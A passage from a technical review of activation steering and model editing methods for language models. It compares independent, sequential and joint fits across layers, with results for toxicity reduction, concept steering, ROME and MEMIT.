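| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B, attention | mean shift | 1.12 ± 0.35 | 1.06 ± 0.17 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention | line | 0.97 ± 0.39 | 0.90 ± 0.33 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, post-block normalization | mean shift | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
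| Gemma2-2B, post-block normalization | line | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | mean shift | 1.40 ± 0.29 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | line | 1.38 ± 0.24 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

The sequential fit had lower toxicity in all six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points, and the error bars overlap every time. When a language model judged toxicity instead, the sequential fit did better in five comparisons, by 0.26 to 1.13 points, and slightly worse in the sixth.

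Perplexity was also higher with the sequential fit in all six, by 0.10 to 0.25. A slightly stronger edit would also lower toxicity and raise perplexity, so showing that refitting helps would require comparing the two fits at equal perplexity.

The independent fits show no obvious overshoot, perhaps because both places in the table edit a block's output before the block adds it to the residual stream. If every block's output moves by its own gap, the stream moves by the total gap, apart from the blocks' responses to their changed inputs. Independent edits to the stream itself could overshoot, as in the two-layer example.

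In the main experiments, Linear-AcT lowered toxicity from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama3-8B. The reduction on Gemma was proportionally smaller when a language model judged toxicity, from 13.42% to 4.14%. Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3%.

Mean-AcT did about as well, with toxicity of 0.54% on Gemma and 1.38% on Llama, so the fitted slope did not reduce toxicity further. ITI, which fits each head on the unedited network, came fairly close, with 0.74% and 1.60%. But it needed a strength of 8 on Gemma and 3 on Llama, whereas both versions of AcT worked best at 1.

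The slope was more useful for making Gemma write about a chosen concept. Linear-AcT had its largest effect at a strength of about 1, compared with 2.5 for Mean-AcT and 5 for ITI. A fitted line seems to give a better default strength, which reduces the searching needed to find one.

### TopoSteer: choosing the layers again too

Refitting may also change which layers are worth steering. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with TopoSteer, a method that ranks layers without trying them out. At each layer, it computes the difference vector for each pair of texts, treats these vectors as points, and measures the length of the shortest tree that connects them. Layers whose vectors are more widely spread score higher. LayerNavigator, an older method, ranks layers higher when the two kinds of text are easy to separate and the differences point the same way.

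The independent version of TopoSteer computes the scores and steering vectors in one pass over the data, then adds the vectors at the K best layers together. The sequential version adds a vector at the best layer, reruns the data through the steered model, recomputes all the vectors and scores, and picks the best remaining layer. It therefore needs K passes over the data.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both versions on five models and six personality traits, such as conscientiousness. They measured the average probability of the answer that fits the trait. With three steered layers, the results were:

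| Model | Unsteered | TopoSteer, independent | TopoSteer, sequential | LayerNavigator, independent | LayerNavigator, sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3B | 66.73% | 80.49% | 78.13% | 75.12% | 75.17% |
| Llama-8B | 77.62% | 85.91% | 85.58% | 86.43% | 85.24% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26% | 61.07% | 61.22% | 66.20% | 66.48% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24% | 85.88% | 85.66% | 84.97% | 86.30% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68% | 83.66% | 83.33% | 81.75% | 82.87% |

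The extra passes of sequential fitting brought no general improvement. TopoSteer has two variants, one of which ignores the lengths of the difference vectors. Across both variants, with two and three steered layers, the sequential version scored lower in 17 of 20 comparisons, and by about half a point on average across all 20. LayerNavigator gained from sequential fitting in four of five models with three steered layers, but in only two of five with two.

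The reason may be that the same vector is added to both texts in a pair. As in Linear-AcT, this leaves the difference between the texts unchanged unless later layers respond to the vector differently for each text. Re-extraction is therefore a poor measure of how much of the desired change the first vector has already made.

The order of the layers matters too, because an edit can't affect earlier layers. On Qwen-3B, the variant that ignores lengths puts the last layer first for all six traits, so re-extraction should leave every other layer's vector and score unchanged. The two-layer average still differed, at 77.63% for the independent version and 76.72% for the sequential one. Even the unsteered model's conscientiousness score differed by 0.8 points between the two sets of results, so differences of under a point on this model are weak evidence about refitting.

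Refitting also did not prevent side effects. Steering three layers of Qwen-32B toward the trait of building alliances raised perplexity from 3.81 to 16.80 with independent fits and to 16.09 with sequential fits. Both fits used the variant that ignores lengths.

The choice of layers can matter far more than refitting. Using independent fits to steer Qwen-3B toward conscientiousness, Nguyen and colleagues got 84.86% by steering layers 33 to 35, but only 51.58% with layers 21 to 23. The unsteered model scored 69.41%.

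### Separate vectors at different layers

A developer may want a model to be both formal and brief, and may already have a vector for each. The simplest approach is to add each vector at the layer where it works best alone. This is an independent fit because neither vector is adjusted for the other. Two studies from 2026 disagree about how well this approach works.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined pairs of writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. When they added each style's vector at its own layer, coherence averaged 40.5 out of 100 on Qwen and 47.7 on Llama. Coherence rose to between 75.9 and 97.0 on Qwen and between 87.6 and 94.5 on Llama when they instead scaled the two vectors to unit length, averaged them and added the result at a single layer. They suggest that vectors at different layers amplify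 each other until the text becomes incoherent.

But the two methods also differed in strength. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector alone, choosing the strength that expressed its style most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more. Many vectors may already have been near that limit, so applying two at full strength could easily push coherence below it. The search covered strengths of about 1 to 5 times the vector's own length. The averaging method used a shared strength of twice the typical vector length, which averaging halved, so each style received only about one typical vector length.

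Another of their methods removes the overlap between two vectors and adds each at full strength at its own best layer, which may be the same for both. Its coherence was also low, at 36.8 on Qwen and 56.0 on Llama. When the best layers differed, this method was identical to using separate layers, so it isn't a clean control. Still, excessive total strength explains the results at least as well as amplification between layers does.

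Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, reached a more positive conclusion. They steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters toward another language and a second behaviour, adding each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the vector for concise answers at layer 14. They chose steering strengths using a score that combined success at the target behaviour with the relevance and coherence of the answer. This may have made it easier to add a second vector than Subbiah and colleagues' tuning did.

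The results depended on the pair of behaviours. Steering language together with one other behaviour beat explicit instructions in the prompt on all four models. Steering language and conciseness together generally did worse than prompting on average, and the results varied more between languages. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly at late layers, though part of this may be because some languages need more tokens for the same text.

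This explanation is incomplete because it compares vectors from the same layer. Eight layers transform the change that the language vector makes at layer 6 before the conciseness vector is added at layer 14. Whether the two interfere depends on the angle between that transformed change and the conciseness vector. Kang and colleagues also did not test both vectors at the same layer, so their results don't show that using separate layers made the combinations work.

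### One layer or all of them

If fitting each layer separately caused serious errors, Linear-AcT might do worse when it edits more layers. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) compared Linear-AcT at layer 20 with Linear-AcT at every layer on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

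Editing every layer raised the score from 0.144 to 0.187 on Gemma-2-2B but lowered it from 0.270 to 0.161 on Gemma-2-9B. Jin and colleagues do not say whether they refitted after each layer, so the drop on the larger model could come from uncorrected overshoot or from a failure of sequential fitting. They chose the best of 11 strengths for each concept, which should have limited any overshoot.

All four scores are low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.731 and 1.075 on the two models, and a plain difference of means at layer 20 scored 0.178 and 0.322, better than Linear-AcT at the same layer. Linear-AcT was already weak at one layer, so splitting the fit across layers can't be the only cause of its low scores on this benchmark.

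*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that steering vectors trained together at all layers were nearly at right angles to those trained for a single layer.

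## What changes when steering is trained across all layers together?

LinEAS makes the same kind of edit as Linear-AcT, a scale and a shift for each neuron, but it trains the scales and shifts at all edited layers in one optimization. The vectors in *Steer Like the LLM* pointed in a different direction when trained together, which doesn't necessarily make them better. Comparing LinEAS with Linear-AcT comes closer to showing whether joint training helps, because both make the same kind of edit.

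### How LinEAS fits its maps

LinEAS first runs the target sentences, for example 32 non-toxic ones, through the unedited network. At every place it will edit, it averages each sentence's activations over the tokens and stores the results as fixed targets. It then repeats four steps, usually 1,000 times:

1. Run the 32 toxic sentences through the network with the current edits in place, and average over tokens at every edited place.
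2. For each neuron, sort the 32 toxic values and the 32 target values, pair them by rank, and average the squared differences.
3. Add up the results over all neurons and all edited places.
4. Backpropagate through the edited network and move every scale and shift a little in the direction that lowers the total.

The number that step 2 produces is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. With n sentences, and with u and v for the sorted toxic and target values of neuron j, the loss at place ℓ is

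Δ_ℓ = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (u₍ᵢ₎ⱼ − v₍ᵢ₎ⱼ)²

and the total loss is C = Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ.

The neuron from the Linear-AcT example has values 1, 2 and 3 on toxic sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on non-toxic ones. Before any edit, its distance is (9 + 16 + 25)/3 ≈ 16.7. Adding 4 to every value lowers the distance to (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.7, and the line 2a + 2 lowers it to 0. Linear-AcT finds the same line because the two methods minimize the same quantity when there is only one place to edit. They differ only when there are several.

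The difference is visible in the gradient. Leaving aside the averaging over tokens, the gradient for the shift b_k at place k is

∂C/∂b_k = Σ_{ℓ≥k} Σᵢ J_{k→ℓ}(xᵢ)ᵀ g_{ℓ,i}

Here g_{ℓ,i} is the gradient of Δ_ℓ with respect to sentence i's activation at place ℓ. J_{k→ℓ} is the product of the Jacobians between places k and ℓ, including those of the edits in between. The ℓ = k term measures the mismatch at the edited place and is the only term a layer-by-layer fit uses. The other terms measure how the shift changes the mismatch at every later edited place.

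Since the loss only compares activations at the edited places, LinEAS is a joint fit to a set of local targets.

A joint fit can help only because the maps can't match the targets exactly. If they could, a sequential fit with the same fixed targets would also reach zero loss. Two numbers per neuron can't line up 32 pairs of values exactly, so some mismatch remains at each place, and LinEAS can leave slightly more of it early in the network to reduce it later.

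The joint fit may also correct wrong combinations of neuron values, which Linear-AcT misses. Both methods treat neurons one at a time, since 32 sentences are too few to estimate a distribution over thousands of dimensions. But the next layer mixes the neurons, so a wrong combination at one layer can produce wrong values in single neurons at the next. LinEAS can then adjust the earlier layer's edit to reduce those errors.

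LinEAS can also include a penalty that keeps most neurons unedited:

R = λ₁ Σ_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁) + λ_G Σ_ℓ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂)

where d_ℓ is the number of neurons at place ℓ. The first sum adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. After each gradient step, the optimizer moves every scale a small fixed distance toward 1 and every shift toward 0, and leaves it exactly there if it would otherwise cross. The second sum does the same to whole layers, so a layer that contributes little drops out.

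On Qwen-7B, this penalty cut the edited share from nearly 100% to about 1% with similar toxicity, and both perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved. Most edits in the unpenalized fit were therefore unnecessary. With a strong layer penalty, the fits for five unrelated concepts concentrated on the same few layers.

### The toxicity test

The LinEAS preprint compares the method with Linear-AcT on four models, fitting each edit to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In the main comparison, LinEAS lowered the share of toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT lowered it to 1.60%. LinEAS also left a lower share than Linear-AcT on Qwen-1.5B (1.07% against 1.50%) and Qwen-7B (1.88% against 2.25%), though the error bars overlap on Qwen-1.5B. It had no advantage on DeepSeek-7B (2.30% against 2.23%). LinEAS lowered each model's MMLU accuracy by less than one point and raised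 perplexity by less than 0.7.

But the two methods edited different parts of the network, because Rodríguez and colleagues chose the best kind of location for each. LinEAS edited normalization layers, and Linear-AcT edited attention outputs. On Gemma2-2B, this also gave LinEAS twice as many parameters (0.24 million against 0.12 million), because each of Gemma's layers has two such normalization layers.

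They also tested each method in both kinds of location. TET in the table below is a harder set of prompts, on which the unedited models produced toxic text 13% to 25% of the time.

| Model | Edited place | Toxic %, Linear-AcT | Toxic %, LinEAS | TET toxic %, Linear-AcT | TET toxic %, LinEAS | MMLU %, Linear-AcT | MMLU %, LinEAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | normalization | 1.35 | 0.73 | 7.32 | 4.02 | 51.52 | 52.22 |
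| DeepSeek-7B | normalization | 5.62 | 2.30 | 24.29 | 12.09 | 45.95 | 48.13 |
| Qwen-1.5B | normalization | 2.75 | 1.07 | 25.51 | 12.70 | 57.66 | 59.97 |
| Qwen-7B | normalization | 2.77 | 1.88 | 20.57 | 15.39 | 72.21 | 73.56 |
| Gemma2-2B | attention | 1.60 | 2.10 | 7.76 | 8.78 | 52.43 | 53.27 |
| DeepSeek-7B | attention | 2.23 | 2.30 | 11.08 | 8.46 | 47.71 | 46.35 |
| Qwen-1.5B | attention | 1.50 | 1.50 | 13.88 | 12.03 | 60.09 | 59.53 |
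| Qwen-7B | attention | 2.25 | 2.00 | 16.04 | 13.58 | 73.56 | 71.34 |

The benefit of fitting edits jointly depends heavily on where they are applied. At the normalization layers, LinEAS has lower toxicity and higher MMLU accuracy on all four models. At the attention outputs, the results are mixed. LinEAS has lower toxicity on TET for three models, but it also has lower MMLU accuracy on the same three, so it may have steered them more strongly.

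One possible reason is that the normalization layers rescale different things in different models. In Gemma2, they rescale a block's output before it joins the residual stream. In Qwen and DeepSeek, the layer with the same name rescales the stream on its way into the feed-forward block. The stream already carries the effects of earlier edits, so separately fitted edits there can correct the same gap several times. This would fit the results on DeepSeek, where Linear-AcT raised toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62% and MMLU accuracy fell by more than two points.

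Refitting after each layer wouldn't prevent this kind of overshoot in Linear-AcT, because Linear-AcT sends the target sentences through the earlier edits too. LinEAS fits all layers jointly and takes its targets from the unedited network, and either difference could explain the gap. A sequential fit with fixed targets would separate their effects.

This explanation doesn't work for Gemma, where LinEAS had about half the toxicity of Linear-AcT at the same places, although with slightly higher perplexity (15.46 against 15.08). This result is the preprint's best evidence for joint fitting itself, but it comes from one model. The original tests of Linear-AcT reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B to 0.56% at the same kind of place, from a similar starting point, so details of the setup can evidently matter as much as the choice between the two methods.

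### More sentences and harder prompts

If separate fitting were the main problem with Linear-AcT, more data shouldn't help it much. But with 1,024 sentences of each kind instead of 32, most of the difference in toxicity disappeared:

| Model | Toxic %, Linear-AcT | Toxic %, LinEAS | TET toxic %, Linear-AcT | TET toxic %, LinEAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.07 | 0.95 | 6.08 | 3.46 |
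| DeepSeek-7B | 1.42 | 1.70 | 9.39 | 9.49 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 11.61 | 12.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.65 | 1.52 | 13.60 | 13.92 |

LinEAS still has a clear advantage over Linear-AcT only on TET with Gemma. On that model, ITI had lower toxicity than both methods, at 0.30% on the ordinary prompts and 2.68% on TET, even though it fits the edit at every place using the unedited network. LinEAS had lower MMLU accuracy than Linear-AcT on three of the four models.

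Much of the advantage with 32 sentences therefore probably came from making better use of scarce data. However, LinEAS still compared only 32 sentences at a time during training, so it may not have got the full benefit of the larger set. It also ran for 10,000 steps, which had harmed utility in the smaller setting.

Rodríguez and colleagues write in the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *LinEAS* (2025) that locally tuned maps cause "unintended shifts when used out-of-sample". The toxicity test doesn't establish this, because lower toxicity on new prompts could mean either that an edit generalizes better or that it fitted the original sentences better to begin with.

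In the main comparison with 32 sentences, LinEAS removed 52% of Qwen-7B's toxicity on ordinary prompts and 39% on the harder TET prompts, while Linear-AcT removed 43% and 36%. LinEAS did better on both sets but lost more of its effect on the harder one. The same happened on Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, but on Gemma Linear-AcT lost more. This is only a rough check, but if joint fitting mainly improved generalization, one would expect LinEAS to keep more of its effect than Linear-AcT on harder prompts.

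The preprint also tests a method that computes its loss at the model's output. It fine-tunes small additions to the weights by reinforcement learning, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. On TET, this method reached 5.07% toxicity on DeepSeek-7B and 6.59% on Qwen-7B, less than half the LinEAS figures, with about the same MMLU accuracy. However, the same classifier supplied the reward and did the final grading. The method also had several times as many trainable parameters as LinEAS and took 5,940 seconds to fit, about ten times as long.

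### Combining two separately trained edits

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether edits still work when combined. They trained a separate map to make Gemma2-2B write about each of five concepts: day, night, elephants, football and fishing. To combine two concepts, they applied one map after the other at every edited place. The model then continued the words "Once upon a time" 200 times, and another language model judged which concepts appeared.

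| Measure | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept appears, its own map only | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| A given concept appears, both maps | 0.17 | about 0.52 |
| Both concepts appear, both maps | 0.013 | 0.19 |

Linear-AcT was better than LinEAS with one concept but almost always failed with two. For fishing and elephants, 25 of the 200 LinEAS continuations contained both concepts. Only two Linear-AcT continuations did, and both were barely readable.

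LinEAS reached 0.19 when fitted with a sparsity penalty, which Linear-AcT doesn't have. It still reached 0.16 without the penalty, so sparsity explains little of the difference between the two methods. Asking for both concepts in the prompt gave 0.17.

This is closer to a test of generalization than the toxicity results are, because each map receives activations that the other map has already changed. The test is demanding for any map. For example, a map that halves the differences between a neuron's values before shifting them also halves the change that the previous map made.

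Strength is again a possible explanation. Since the LinEAS maps had less effect on their own, they may have been gentler, and two gentle edits are easier to combine than two strong ones. The earlier experiments on combining writing styles had the same problem. One could test this by running Linear-AcT at the strength where it also reaches 0.73 on single concepts, combining the maps, and measuring how much of the gap remains.

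### Steering images

LinEAS also works on image generators. Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on DMD2, which makes an image in a single step, so backpropagation only has to pass through the network once. They trained LinEAS and Linear-AcT to produce five visual styles from 32 source and 32 target prompts. The two methods matched the styles about equally well on an automatic measure, with scores of 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Linear-AcT.

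The methods differed much more in a human evaluation than on the style measure. Ten participants chose which image best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the unedited image. They picked LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI 12.4%. The difference may be larger because participants judged faithfulness to the original image as well as style.

Joint fits for images may also need less computation than the published settings use. In the notes to the LinEAS code, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues say that 50 steps instead of 1,000, with a higher learning rate, give good results for most styles.

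### Learning when to steer

The methods so far edit every token, whether or not the text is toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate at each layer that decides how strongly to apply the edit. Their method, DSAS, replaces a token's activation t with

(1 − h(t)) t + h(t) T(t)

The gate h(t) is a logistic regression's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. The usual version trains each layer's gate separately, on the unedited network. An end-to-end version trains all the gates together with the LinEAS maps.

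When trained jointly with only the LinEAS loss, the gates opened almost fully for every token, because nothing in the loss rewarded leaving harmless text alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore added a set of neutral sentences and a penalty on any change to those sentences' activations.

They compared the methods by choosing, for each one, the strength that gave the lowest toxicity on TET while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. All methods edited the attention outputs:

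| Method | Qwen-1.5B, toxic % | Gemma2-2B, toxic % | Qwen-7B, toxic % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| CAA, separate gates | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| LinEAS, separate gates | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| LinEAS, joint gates (ReLU) | 5.18 | 1.64 | 12.89 |
| LinEAS, joint gates (sigmoid) | 6.11 | 0.91 | 14.83 |

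Without gates, LinEAS beat ITI on all three models but beat CAA, which uses a plain difference of means, on only one. This comparison somewhat understates LinEAS's performance, because on the other two models it used less of the allowed utility loss than CAA did. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider LinEAS the best of the three ungated methods across the full range of steering strengths.

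Separate gates helped every method. Training the gates jointly gave better results than training them separately only for Gemma. On the Qwen models, separate gates did better or about equally well, even though they were trained on activations that no earlier edit had changed.

This may be because a gate automatically corrects for earlier edits. In the two-layer example, independent fits added 1 and then 0.5, which overshot. Suppose each edit has a gate that is fully open at the source value and closed at the target value. After the first edit, the activation already has the target value when it reaches layer 2, so the second gate closes and its edit adds nothing. This gives the same result as a sequential fit, without refitting.

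Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues similarly conclude that the mismatch between training on unedited activations and running on edited ones matters little in practice. Their joint version also drops a step that reduces the number of dimensions before the regression, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of joint training. But it suggests that an edit that responds to its input can avoid some of the errors caused by fitting layers separately, even without a joint fit.

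### More layers or a joint fit?

A joint fit requires edits at several layers, so the benefits of editing more layers can easily be mistaken for benefits of fitting them jointly. The preprint's CAA results show how much the number of layers matters when each layer is fitted independently. With 32 sentences, adding the vector at one middle layer of Gemma2-2B left 4.93% of continuations toxic, no better than the unedited model's 4.00%. Adding vectors at many layers lowered this to 0.80%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 53.03% to 26.86%, close to guessing.

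Comparing LinEAS with the one-layer version of CAA would therefore mix up two changes. The many-layer version had about the same toxicity as LinEAS, so the joint fit wasn't necessary for a strong effect, but the two methods differed in how much they damaged the model. More data also reduced this damage. With 1,024 sentences, the many-layer CAA edit left Gemma with 46.44% on MMLU. The strength of the edit also matters, as CAA kept 51.79% in the DSAS comparison, where Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues limited the loss of utility.

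One way to separate the number of layers from strength is to give each edit the same total effect on the output. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, do this for networks that choose actions, such as chess moves. Their method takes a small set of recorded decisions and computes how a change in the activation h would alter the probability of each action taken. It then averages these gradients, weighting them by how well things turned out:

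v = average of (G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the reward that followed, and b is a typical reward used for comparison. The edit adds a multiple of v to the activation. Because the gradient starts at the network's output, the method accounts for every downstream layer even when it edits only one layer.

In a small grid world with two routes to a goal, Poupart and colleagues tried to make a network prefer the upper route. CAA had almost no effect, and the probability of that route went from 0.43 to 0.41. The network's activation at the fork is the same whichever route it goes on to take, so the difference of means there is zero. Fitting all layers jointly would not help CAA here as long as its loss only compared activations at the fork. Policy gradient steering raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82.

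The grid-world edit covers two layers. In a separate test of where to edit, editing either layer alone gave a probability of 0.81, and editing both gave 0.86. The method takes only one gradient step, so both gradients come from the unedited network, although Poupart and colleagues describe the two edits as jointly fitted. Fitting each layer separately would give the same two directions, so the small gain comes from editing a second layer.

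The chess experiments hold the total change constant. Poupart and colleagues fitted edits that made a chess network better at three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), and scaled each edit so that it changed the network's move probabilities by the same amount. They then measured how much the log-probability of the correct move rose:

| Layers edited | One tactic's edit alone | All three edits together |
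| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest block | 0.417 | 0.765 |
| Latest block | 0.152 | 0.104 |
| All six blocks | 0.403 | 0.805 |

For a single tactic, editing six blocks was no better than editing only the earliest one, though it helped a little when all three edits were active. The choice of block mattered much more than the number of blocks, which fits the results on choosing layers for TopoSteer.

Giving each tactic its own block made little difference either. The combined gain was 0.764 with all three edits in the same block, and 0.754 or 0.774 with the edits in different blocks, depending on which tactic went where. In this network, edits at different layers didn't seem to amplify each other much.

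Poupart and colleagues also tried more gradient steps on all six blocks. After the first step, each new gradient depends on the changes already made at the other blocks, so the edits are fitted jointly. Going from one step to ten lowered the gain for single tactics from 0.403 to 0.380 but raised the combined gain from 0.805 to 0.852. LinEAS showed the same pattern, with weaker single edits that combined better. In the chess network, however, the combined edits also changed the move probabilities more after ten steps than after one, so part of the improvement may again come from a stronger total edit.

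## How does model editing divide one factual change among several layers?

Fact editing with ROME and MEMIT requires two fits, whereas steering requires one. The first is a search for a target derived from the model's output, and the second, at the edited layer, writes this target into the weights. MEMIT edits several layers, so it also needs a rule for how much of the change each layer supplies.

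### ROME: one fact in one layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and then restored one internal activation at a time to its original value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs.

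Some model editing methods treat a middle feed-forward block as a memory. If we ignore normalization and the final bias, the block outputs W₂k, where k = σ(W₁h + b₁). The vector k acts as a key that identifies the subject, and the matrix W₂ turns this key into a value, which the block adds to the residual stream. Storing a new fact means changing W₂ so that the subject's key produces a different value.

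To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key at the token "Needle", averaged over 50 short random beginnings so that it depends less on the preceding text. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. The loss also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". This search leaves the weights alone, and its result is an output-derived target. A closed-form update then writes the target into the weights:

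W₂′ = W₂ + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / q, where r = v − W₂k and q = kᵀC⁻¹k

The matrix C summarizes the keys from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the update along directions that many other keys share. Multiplying W₂′ by k gives W₂k + r = v, so the edited layer produces exactly the target value for this key.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, several layers could also share one fact, which may reduce the change needed at each layer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL amplifies the signal at its single layer 35-fold, while MEMIT, which edits several layers, makes smaller changes at each.

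### MEMIT: many facts in several layers

In GPT-J, repeated ROME edits worked well for up to 10 facts but got worse from 32 onwards. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave the desired answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME.

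MEMIT edits a range of critical layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer when δ is added to the residual stream at the subject's last token, after the last critical layer, L. The target hidden state is z = h_L + δ.

The weights come from regularized least squares. Suppose the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of M₁ are the values they should produce, and K₀ and M₀ are the same for existing memories. At each layer, MEMIT looks for the update Δ that minimizes

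‖(W₂ + Δ)K₁ − M₁‖² + ‖(W₂ + Δ)K₀ − M₀‖²

Assume that training has already fitted the old memories as well as possible, so W₂K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, where R = M₁ − W₂K₁

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ. Nobody has a list of a model's existing memories, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from keys computed on ordinary text. It then multiplies the estimate by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old memories more strongly.

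It also makes the new write less complete. For a single fact, the formula simplifies to

Δk = r · q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

If q = 1, the layer writes only half of its residual. ROME's update has q in place of 1 + q, so it writes the whole residual. Meng and colleagues found that, when there were few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT to rephrased prompts but preserved unrelated facts slightly less well. They suggest that ROME generalized better probably because it has to write the whole residual. So how strongly one layer is regularized may affect generalization, however many layers share the edit.

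MEMIT spreads the change because smaller changes to the weights tend to do less damage elsewhere. At layer l, it sets the residual to

r_l = (z − h_L)/(L − l + 1)

For consecutive critical layers, the denominator is the number of layers still to edit, including the current one.

### Does MEMIT measure the residual again after each write?

MEMIT measures h_L again after each write and divides the remaining residual by the number of layers left to edit. With five layers and a residual of 10, each write is 2 (10/5, then 8/4, and so on), provided every write reaches layer L intact. If h_L came from the unedited model throughout, MEMIT would fit each layer independently. The formula would then make little sense, because the writes would be 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, which add up to more than twice the needed total.

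Meng and colleagues call z − h_L the "remaining" residual, and they explain in a figure caption that they collect the activations again after each layer's write. The pseudocode in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* is less clear, because it reruns the current layer with the updated weights but has no separate line that recomputes h_L. Two later papers, *MetaKE* (2026) and *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), remove this doubt by describing a new forward pass before each write.

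MEMIT fits its edits sequentially, and re-measuring between layers corrects for how much of the change the earlier layers have supplied. Its target z stays fixed, whereas Linear-AcT passes its target sentences through the earlier edits.

MEMIT's stated goal is to choose the updates at all critical layers jointly, so that h_L comes as close as possible to z. It approximates this solution one layer at a time, without revising the layers it has already updated.

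### What happens when part of each write gets lost

Suppose the residual is 10 and only half of each earlier write survives to the last of five layers. If each layer writes exactly its share, the rule gives:

| Layer | Residual before | Write | Change at the last layer | Residual after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 2.63 | 1.31 | 6.56 |
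| 4 | 6.56 | 3.28 | 1.64 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 0 |

The last layer must write 4.92 instead of 2. Without re-measurement, five writes of 2 would change the last layer by only 6 and leave a gap of 4.

The uneven split is surprisingly close to optimal. A joint fit that minimizes the sum of squared writes would write 2.5 at each of the first four layers and 5 at the last, for a sum of 50, compared with 50.9 for the sequential fit. When the change only shrinks as it passes through the network, re-measurement recovers nearly all the benefit of a joint fit.

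Regularization also keeps real layers from writing their full share. Chen and colleagues found that each layer wrote about half of its share in AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that keeps its updates away from directions that existing keys use. If each layer in the example writes half its share and half of that survives, 36% of the residual remains at the end.

This is very close to what happens in MEMIT. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, edited 2,000 facts from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, into Llama3-8B-Instruct. They measured how much of the residual remained after each write:

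| Residual remaining after the write at | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example with both losses | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
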